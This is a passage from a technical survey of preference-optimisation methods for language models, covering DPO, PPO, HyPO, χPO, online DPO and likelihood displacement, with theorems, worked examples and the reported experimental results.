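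In the earlier example about the sky, the reference model gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. A policy that always writes C gives it 100 times its reference probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}=100$. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) can give C at most 22%, or 22 times its reference probability. The table repeats the calculation for lower reference probabilities of C.

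| Reference probability of C | Largest ratio for any policy | Largest probability of C within 0.5 nats | Largest ratio within 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 22% | 22 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{6}$ | 5.1% | 51,000 |
| $10^{-20}$ | $10^{20}$ | 1.2% | $1.2\times10^{18}$ |

The KL limit therefore does little to control the ratio for very rare responses. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio, which grows slowly, and weights it by the policy's own probability for the response. Putting 1% of the probability on a response to which the reference model gives $10^{-20}$ costs only

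$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-20}}+0.99\,\log 0.99\approx 0.40\text{ nats}$$

even though the ratio is $10^{18}$. As exact strings, long responses are often this improbable.

### Song and colleagues' theorems

Song and colleagues assume that both methods have learned a reward $\hat r$ whose mean squared error over the reference model's responses is at most $\epsilon$. For PPO, $\hat r$ is the explicit reward model's score. For DPO, it is the implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt.

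They prove that DPO can still fail completely without global coverage. Their proof is the three-response counterexample from the previous section, whose policy meets the accuracy condition but scores minus infinity on the shared objective $J$. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall is limited:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)$$

For reinforcement learning, they add the assumption that every learned score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. Local coverage is then enough:

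$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RL}})=O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The two upper bounds have the same proof. Write $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$ for the reward error. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ is the best possible policy for $\hat r$, so it can fall short of $\pi^*$ only because of errors in $\hat r$:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[e(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[e(y)]$$

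The policy falls short of the optimal policy by overrating its own responses or underrating the optimal policy's. If neither policy produces any response more than $C$ times as often as the reference model, the mean squared error over pairs of responses is at most $C^2$ times as large when the pairs are drawn from these two policies instead of the reference model. Taking the square root gives the factor $C$ in the theorems.

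The limit on the KL divergence follows from the formula for the optimum, $\log(\pi_{\text{RL}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})=\hat r/\beta-\log Z$. The score $\hat r$ lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, so $Z$, which is an average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, is at least $e^{-R'/\beta}$. The log-ratio of every response is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$, and so is the KL divergence, which averages these log-ratios. If the true rewards also lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the same argument shows that $\pi^*$ is inside the ball.

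### How much the bounded rewards explain

For an ordinary language model, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite but enormous, so the theorems put an upper limit on each method's loss. The limit is smaller for reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that DPO does worse. Song and colleagues say they have not established whether reinforcement learning needs local coverage.

The separation depends on a reward model's scores being bounded while DPO's implicit reward is unbounded. But Song and colleagues also prove that DPO would have the same guarantee as reinforcement learning if it considered only policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. This suggests that, in the theory, the guarantee depends on limiting KL divergence, and that an explicit reward model is one way to do this.

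The limit is also loose when $\beta$ is small, as in the previous section's example of bounded scores. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is 40 nats. Suppose the reference model gives a bad response a probability of one in a million. Its true reward is −1 but the reward model scores it +1, while every other response has a true reward and a score of 0. The mean squared error is only 0.000004, but the optimum multiplies the bad response's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and raises its probability to 99.8%. A real PPO run might still avoid this outcome if it never samples the response.

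Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, qualify the separation from the other side. They prove that offline methods such as DPO and IPO can approach their best policy $\pi^\star$ if the data cover that policy alone. They assume that the network can represent $\pi^\star$ and that no log-probability is larger than $L/4$ in absolute value. If the trained policy's loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss of $\pi^\star$, then

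$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{L}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}$$

Here $C$ measures how well the data cover $\pi^\star$, and $c$ is the curvature of the loss. The assumption about log-probabilities already implies a form of global coverage, because if the reference model gives every response a probability of at least $e^{-L/4}$, no probability ratio can exceed $e^{L/4}$. This result therefore doesn't contradict Song and colleagues. The assumption also makes the guarantee weak for language models. If some response has a probability of $10^{-20}$, $L$ must be at least 184 and $e^L$ is about $10^{80}$.

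The curvature $c$ matters when choosing a loss. DPO's loss flattens as the margin between two responses grows, while IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better than DPO's on a summarisation task, as their bound suggests.

### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues' remedy for DPO is to enforce the KL limit during training. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), minimises

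$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It computes the first term on the stored pairs and estimates the second from new responses sampled from the current policy, which need no labels or reward model. If the probability of a response outside the pairs has risen from $10^{-20}$ to 1%, that response makes up about one in a hundred new samples, and its log-ratio of 41 produces a large penalty.

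Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge. With 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4%, against 42.2% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 27.1, against 44.9. With 2.8 billion, the win rates were 50.5% and 44.4%, and the divergences were 49.0 and 69.0. The win rates are more informative, because a method that penalises KL divergence should reduce it. The improvement in win rate is clearer for the larger model, because each method's win rate on the smaller one had a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points over three runs, which is more than half the gap.

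In a general chat test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HyPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 30.7%, and DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, another chat test, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summarisation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may therefore miss some of PPO's advantages, such as a reward model that generalises better than DPO's implicit reward.

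### Replacing KL with a stronger penalty

HyPO applies the KL penalty where DPO lacks it, but the penalty is still weak on rare responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which depends on the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right],\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=1+2D_{\chi^2}$$

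The policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is 0.40 nats has a $C^\pi$ of about $10^{16}$. $C^\pi$ limits how far reward errors can grow when the policy changes. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times its root mean square under the reference model. KL divergence gives no comparable limit.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in DPO with $z+\log z$. The added $z$ produces the χ² penalty. The logarithm is still needed because the χ² penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, and the step that turns a reward into a policy then fails. χPO also clips the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair.

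If the true rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimum under χPO's penalty raises a response's probability by a factor of at most about $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. For the overrated one-in-a-million response, with $\beta=0.05$, χPO's optimum would make the response only 18 times as common, raising it to 0.0018% of all responses. The increase would be just as small if the score of +1 were correct.

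Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the policy's mean true reward is at most about $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}$ below that of any comparison policy $\pi'$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. The data therefore need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. In the sky example, $C^{\pi'}$ is 1.67 for always writing A and 100 for always writing C, so the same guarantee needs about 60 times as many pairs for C. This bound omits several factors, including one that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities that developers don't know. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind.

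An example with four responses illustrates how χPO differs from DPO. One response has a true reward of 1/2 and makes up half of what the reference model writes. Two others are equally rare, with rewards of 1 and 0. The fourth also has a reward of 0. If each rare response has a probability of 0.05%, a dataset of 1,000 pairs has about a 14% chance of containing neither, in which case neither method can identify the better one from the data. If training then settles on the wrong one, with $\beta=0.05$, DPO's policy gives it 96% of the probability, while χPO's gives it 0.5% and almost always writes the response with a reward of 1/2.

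In an experiment on the same summarisation task, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and had GPT-4o judge its summaries.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training is longer or the penalty is weaker. Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ favours χPO somewhat, since its penalty is stronger for the same value. The results are therefore good evidence that χPO is harder to over-train, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.

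### Coverage that improves during training

All these results assume a fixed sampling distribution. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses an online version of DPO in which the sampling distribution changes. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and training minimises the DPO loss on the new pairs only. The reference model stays the same in every round.

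The proof describes each response by a list of numerical features, and a policy has one adjustable weight per feature. This allows a label on one response to provide information about similar ones. The sampling policy covers the target well if it produces enough variation in every feature that varies under the target. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the policy's weights and the target's after round $k$, and let $C(d)$ be the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance $d$ of the target. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one round gives

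$$d_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(d_k)}{n}$$

If the batch is large enough, the first update brings the policy closer to the target. Being closer gives the policy better coverage, so the next batch of the same size is more informative and the next error is smaller.

For example, with the crude limit $C(d)=e^{2d}$ and a starting distance of 3, $C$ is about 403. With 1,000 pairs per round and all constants set to 1, the online learner's distance falls to about 0.63, then 0.06, then 0.03. An offline learner's squared error stays at $403/n$, so it would need roughly 360,000 pairs to come as close as the online learner does with 3,000. The omitted constants would change these numbers, but Kim and colleagues prove that there is a gap in the worst case. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, any offline learner needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs, while the online learner needs about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ or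 $C\log(R/\epsilon)$, whichever is larger, where $R$ is now the starting distance.

The batch size must exceed a threshold proportional to the initial coverage constant. In the example, with 30 pairs per round, the formula gives a distance of 3.7 after the first round, so it doesn't guarantee any progress. Online sampling therefore still needs initial coverage. If the starting policy almost never writes anything that resembles the best responses, the first batch won't contain the information that later rounds need. Kim and colleagues also propose mixing the policy's own responses with responses from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to vary every feature. In their theory, this removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds, but someone must first know the features and compute the distribution for every prompt.

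The theorem also assumes that the judge labels every new pair according to the true preferences. PPO usually has no such judge. It samples new responses but scores them with a reward model trained on old comparisons, so its samples may move closer to the target without providing any new information about what people prefer.

Kim and colleagues used a fixed reward model as the judge in their experiments. On summarisation, online DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO trained for five passes over the first round's pairs levelled off and then got worse. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, online DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three rounds, while offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes. The results fit the theory, but in the summarisation test the online method trained on five times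 as many distinct pairs, so some of its gain could come from having more labels.

Keeping the original reference model matters too. Kim and colleagues warn that replacing it with the latest policy after each round would apply the reward again every time, so $K$ rounds would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. The online DPO procedure in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does make this replacement, to move both the reference model and the data towards better responses. In the sky example with $\beta=1$, five exact rounds would give response C a probability of 99.7%, instead of 9% with a fixed reference model. That would be an improvement if C's reward of 3 were correct, but would compound the mistake otherwise.

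## Where probability goes when both training responses become less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses during training even though the loss improves. Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability that the training responses lose must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

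The preferred response always gained probability in the toy model, but shared weights remove that guarantee. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights. A small DPO step on one pair then changes the preferred response by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\eta\beta\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The first term, $\|g_w\|^2$, is the preferred response's gain from being pushed up, and the second, $g_w\cdot g_l$, is its loss when the same step pushes the rejected response down. The preferred response becomes less likely if the second term is larger than the first. That can happen only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$, so similarity between the responses is not enough.

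### Training on a single prompt

Displacement can happen even with short responses and a small dataset. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one token as the answer. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

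| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

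The largest drop, in the first row, was harmless because the tokens that gained probability have the same meaning. The smaller drop in the last row was worse because training the model to prefer one negative answer to another made a positive answer more likely. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

### Why "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

Before it picks a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ also has a vector of its own, the unembedding $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$. With one-token responses, DPO can widen the gap between the two logits by moving $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This changes the logit of every other token as well:

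$$\Delta s_z\ \propto\ W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big)$$

As a simplified example, suppose the tokens' vectors differ only in one number, which measures agreement. It is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and each token also has a fixed amount added to its logit. The number is 1 higher for "No" than for "Never", so training the model to prefer "No" moves $h$ towards agreement. If "No" starts at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, moving $h$ by 1 lowers "No" to 53% and "Never" to 1%, and raises "Yes" to 46%. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times.

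Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which helps "No", as in the toy model. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

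$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score is high when the preferred response's hidden embeddings overlap more with the rejected response's than with themselves. It has the same form as the displacement condition above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and computing it takes only one pass of the data through the model. The score is an approximation, partly because the full theory behind it treats hidden embeddings as if training could set them freely. The theory also weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2, and CHES sets all of these coefficients to 1 because most are positive in practice.

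To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public datasets and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, preferred responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and they became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

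In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score.

### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues also tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked which were refusals. Refusals counted as better than other responses, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

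After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Each model had generated the responses in its training pairs before DPO began, so starting with on-policy data does not prevent catastrophic displacement.

Razin and colleagues prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again with larger shares. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred responses' probability also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Filtering might limit the damage simply by shrinking the dataset, but refusals also became rarer when they trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of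 two non-refusals, which supports their view that pairs of similar responses are the problem.

They don't think displacement is always this harmful. DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that the displacement there is mostly benign.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation, which doesn't depend on the meaning of the tokens. It starts with a softmax where training pushes down only one option $l$, which is the same as a policy-gradient step on $l$ with an advantage of −1. By the earlier formula, the log-probability of any other option $u$ changes by about $\eta\,(\pi(u)+\pi(l)-C)$, where $C$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. So $u$ loses probability if $\pi(u)+\pi(l)$ is less than $C$, even though nothing pushes it down directly. The table applies this to the earlier example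 with four responses, where $C\approx0.46$. Its entries are changes in log-probability for a small step, divided by the learning rate.

| Response pushed down | Response at 0.6 | Response at 0.3 | Response at 0.0999 | Response at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one at 0.6 | −0.26 | +0.44 | +0.24 | +0.14 |
| The one at 0.3 | +0.44 | −0.86 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| The one at 0.0001 | +0.14 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −1.46 |

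When training pushes down the most likely response, all the others gain probability, but when it pushes down the rarest, only the most likely one gains. Even the response with probability 0.3 loses. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the response pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. Whether the rest gain or lose depends on the distribution. If it is uniform, they all gain equally, but if one response has nearly all the probability, they all lose.

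Squeezing is strongest when the policy would hardly ever write the rejected response, and offline preference data often contain such responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same problem in models that process images and text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have low probability under the model but still produce a large, noisy gradient.

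DPO also pushes the preferred response up, and this can cancel the squeeze. If both responses have the same text before a given token, the upward and downward pushes leave all other logits unchanged, as in the toy model. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this but argue that squeezing dominates when the preceding texts differ. In a typical pair, the preceding texts differ for every token after the first one where the responses disagree.

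Their experiments used Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked how DPO changed the probabilities of many responses that were not in the training data, including paraphrases of both responses in a pair. Nearly all became less likely. Paraphrases of the preferred response fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, so the model did learn something about which kind of answer was better.

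To find which tokens gained probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The sum of these rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, which is far more training than DPO normally gets. These tokens don't necessarily form a response the model would write, because the model predicted each one from the preceding text of the preferred response, not from its own earlier choices. The rise still shows that predictions became much more concentrated, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference tuning.

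Squeezing should be weaker if the rejected responses are more likely, so Ren and Sutherland tried raising their probability by running supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair before ordinary DPO. After this first step, the model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned only on preferred responses, as judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

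### Dispersion onto unseen responses

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) give a different account in *3D-Properties*, which describes three properties of DPO: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses onto unseen responses. They derive the first two from the same ratio of gradients that Ma and colleagues used, which doesn't show how far training moves each probability. For the third, they argue that the preferred response's probability falls with the rejected one's because the two responses share tokens and patterns, and that the lost probability disperses randomly.

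One illustration uses a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appear in the preference data. During training, the preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it, and the two unseen responses gained. This shift toward unseen responses, called dispersion, was mildest when both responses in each pair started with a high probability, as they would if the policy had written them.

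The two accounts differ mainly on how many unseen responses gain probability. Squeezing moves probability onto the policy's most likely response, which is usually unseen when the training pairs come from another source. It predicts that a few responses gain when the policy already strongly favours some tokens, as language models usually do, and that the gain is spread evenly only when the policy's predictions are nearly uniform. "Randomly" is therefore too strong as a general description, because probabilities summing to 1 means that something must gain but doesn't determine what. Yan and colleagues' network has only two unseen responses, so it provides little evidence about how widely probability spreads. In the decision-tree experiment described earlier, most of the lost probability went to a few of the unseen paths. Embeddings can also affect where it goes, as when "Yes" gained probability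 from a comparison between "No" and "Never".

Yan and colleagues tested how the source of the pairs affected two Baichuan2 models' performance on mathematics problems. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks.

| Source of the pairs | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Policy wrote both responses | 37.1% | 47.5% |
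| Policy wrote only the rejected one | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Policy wrote only the preferred one | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Policy wrote neither | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the theory well, since improbable rejected responses did the most damage. For the larger model, pairs written entirely by others came second and improved on the starting model. Improbability may not explain all the differences, because the sources also differed in quality. The outside preferred responses were the dataset's own solutions, while the outside rejected ones came from a weaker model.

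Pan and colleagues offer a reason why rejected responses are safer when they come from the policy. They prove that if the preferred responses are fixed and the current policy keeps generating the rejected ones, DPO almost reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The gradient of log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses largely cancel. Training then depends mainly on the quality of the preferred responses.

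### Measuring the probability that leaves the pairs

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset. They measured the log of the combined probability of the two responses in a pair, $\log(\pi_w+\pi_l)$. It declined steadily under DPO, and they conclude that probability moved to responses outside the data.

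That conclusion is right about the direction of the change, but the measurement is weak evidence of its size, because exact strings have almost no probability to lose. A response with a log-probability of −130, which is typical of the preferred responses in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, has a probability of about $10^{-56}$. Even if the probability of both responses in every pair fell to zero, the policy's behaviour would barely change. The decline matters if it extends to the many responses that resemble the pair, as Cho and colleagues assume. Ren and Sutherland provide better evidence for this, because they measured paraphrases of the responses directly.

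### Changing the loss

Several methods try to stop the preferred response's probability from falling. A simple one adds a supervised loss on preferred responses, weighted by $\alpha$. At the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, Cho and colleagues calculate that the supervised term pushes this probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. In their small experiment, the supervised term drove the probability towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference model.

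Their own method, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

Even if $\pi_\theta(y_l)$ drops to zero, the mixture is still at least $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, and the loss can then fall further only if the preferred response becomes more likely. If training starts from the reference model and the loss on a pair never rises, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, or half with the recommended $\lambda=0.5$. This guarantee may not hold for every pair when training on a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

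On IFEval, a test of following instructions, BDPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 25.3 with the half-billion-parameter model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, BDPO scored 74.3 and DPO scored 72.7. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so it is hard to tell how much of these small differences is due to chance.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. In the formula at the start of this section, the preferred response's change is then proportional to $\|g_w\|^2-f\,g_w\cdot g_l$, so its probability rises more, or falls less, than under DPO whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive. With a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was positive for 71.4% of test pairs. The method also pushes the rejected response down less, which leaves a smaller margin between the two responses. They found that values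 of $f$ close to 1 gave a good balance between raising the preferred response's probability and keeping the margin large.

Yan and colleagues reduce the same pressure on the rejected response by giving it its own, smaller $\beta$. On a poetry task with $\beta=0.1$ for the preferred response, lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ below 0.08 no longer consistently improved performance. They suggest that with too little pressure on rejected responses, training resembles supervised fine-tuning and generalises less well.

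These changes all act on the responses in the pair. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, instead address what the pairs leave undetermined. They show that, with complete data, the DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(\tfrac12\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(y_1)-h_{\pi_\theta}(y_2)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

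Here $s(y)$ is how often $y$ beats other responses, minus one half. The first term raises the probability of responses that usually win. The second term keeps the policy near the reference model, using the KL divergence between a 50/50 preference and the preference that the policy's implicit rewards predict. It needs no labels, so training could apply it to any response, but standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs.

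If the second term covers every response, the optimum changes the probability of all unlabelled responses by the same factor. The factor is higher for responses that usually win and lower for those that usually lose. Of the three policies that fitted one comparison equally well in the earlier example, only the middle one, which gives $y_3$ a probability of 31%, meets this condition.

Summing over every response is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, treats all unlabelled responses as a single response that has the probability left over from the labelled ones. This fixes the total probability of the unlabelled responses but not how it is divided among them. In a language model, that total is nearly all the probability, so PRO can keep the probability of the labelled responses from falling to zero but does not directly prevent harmful shifts of probability between unlabelled responses.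 Guo and colleagues consider this a minor problem because most unlabelled responses start out extremely improbable. Their argument is less reassuring about squeezing, which moves probability to responses that are already likely.

### Falling likelihoods and better responses

Some fall in the preferred responses' likelihood may be a normal part of improvement. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses is a negative KL divergence:

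$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$$

For responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the two models differ, whether the change is good or bad. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. If that model then reproduces their distribution, the preferred responses are effectively samples from it, so their average log-probability must fall once DPO changes the policy.

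Even at the exact optimum, the average log-probability of the reference model's responses falls. In the sky example with $\beta=1$, the best policy raises the mean reward from 0.63 to 1.00, yet the average log-ratio over those responses is −0.17. *From r to Q* reports that in a summarisation experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, implicit rewards of preferred responses fell after supervised fine-tuning but stayed above zero without it. Razin and colleagues observed displacement without supervised fine-tuning in their single-prompt experiments, so it isn't the only cause.

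Rafailov and colleagues checked whether the declining likelihood of preferred responses hurts quality by comparing it with win rates on held-out prompts. As the likelihood declined, win rates first rose and then fell, much like the over-optimisation curves for reward models. They conclude that decreasing likelihoods are not necessarily a problem, and that under the standard procedure the model can't improve without them. A developer who sees the preferred responses' log-probability fall therefore can't tell from that alone whether the model is getting better, and has to examine its outputs.

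### Negative updates in reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO also push down the probability of responses with negative advantages. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether this makes good responses less likely. They gave models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters mathematics questions, sampled eight answers to each and made one GRPO update per question, starting from the original weights each time. For some questions, the correct answers gained little probability or became less likely. Without the negative updates, the correct answers' log-probabilities generally rose much more.

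The questions most affected had wrong answers that were nearly right, or right answers in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token in such an answer equally, including correct steps that also appear in the successful answers. The theory is close to Razin and colleagues' account of DPO. In both, the overlap between hidden embeddings determines the damage.

Negative updates were still useful overall, since removing them when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues did better by reducing the penalty only on those tokens in wrong answers that most lowered the probability of correct answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools and finds that the effect on correct responses is stronger when the incorrect ones are improbable or resemble them.

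On-policy sampling pushes down improbable responses less often, whereas training on an offline dataset can push down a response in every pass even if the policy hardly ever writes it. Sampling also lets reinforcement learning correct a bad shift. If pushing down "Never" makes "Yes", another bad answer, more likely, the policy soon samples "Yes", and an accurate reward pushes it down too. Standard DPO gets no such signal unless "Yes" is in its data. Reinforcement learning can't make this correction if a learned reward model overrates the responses that have become more likely.

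## How well learned rewards judge unfamiliar responses

The responses that become more common during PPO may be unlike any that people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. DPO's implicit reward also extrapolates, because it assigns a value to every response, including those outside the preference data.

The input to a learned reward can be unfamiliar in two ways. The prompt may be new, as when a model trained on forum posts has to summarise a news article. Or the prompt may be familiar but the response new, as when the policy starts writing in a style that no labeller has judged. PPO causes the second problem because it changes what the policy writes.

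Researchers usually test a reward by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Even a reward that ranks nearly all test pairs correctly could overrate one kind of bad response, which the policy would then learn to write.

### Accuracy on other datasets

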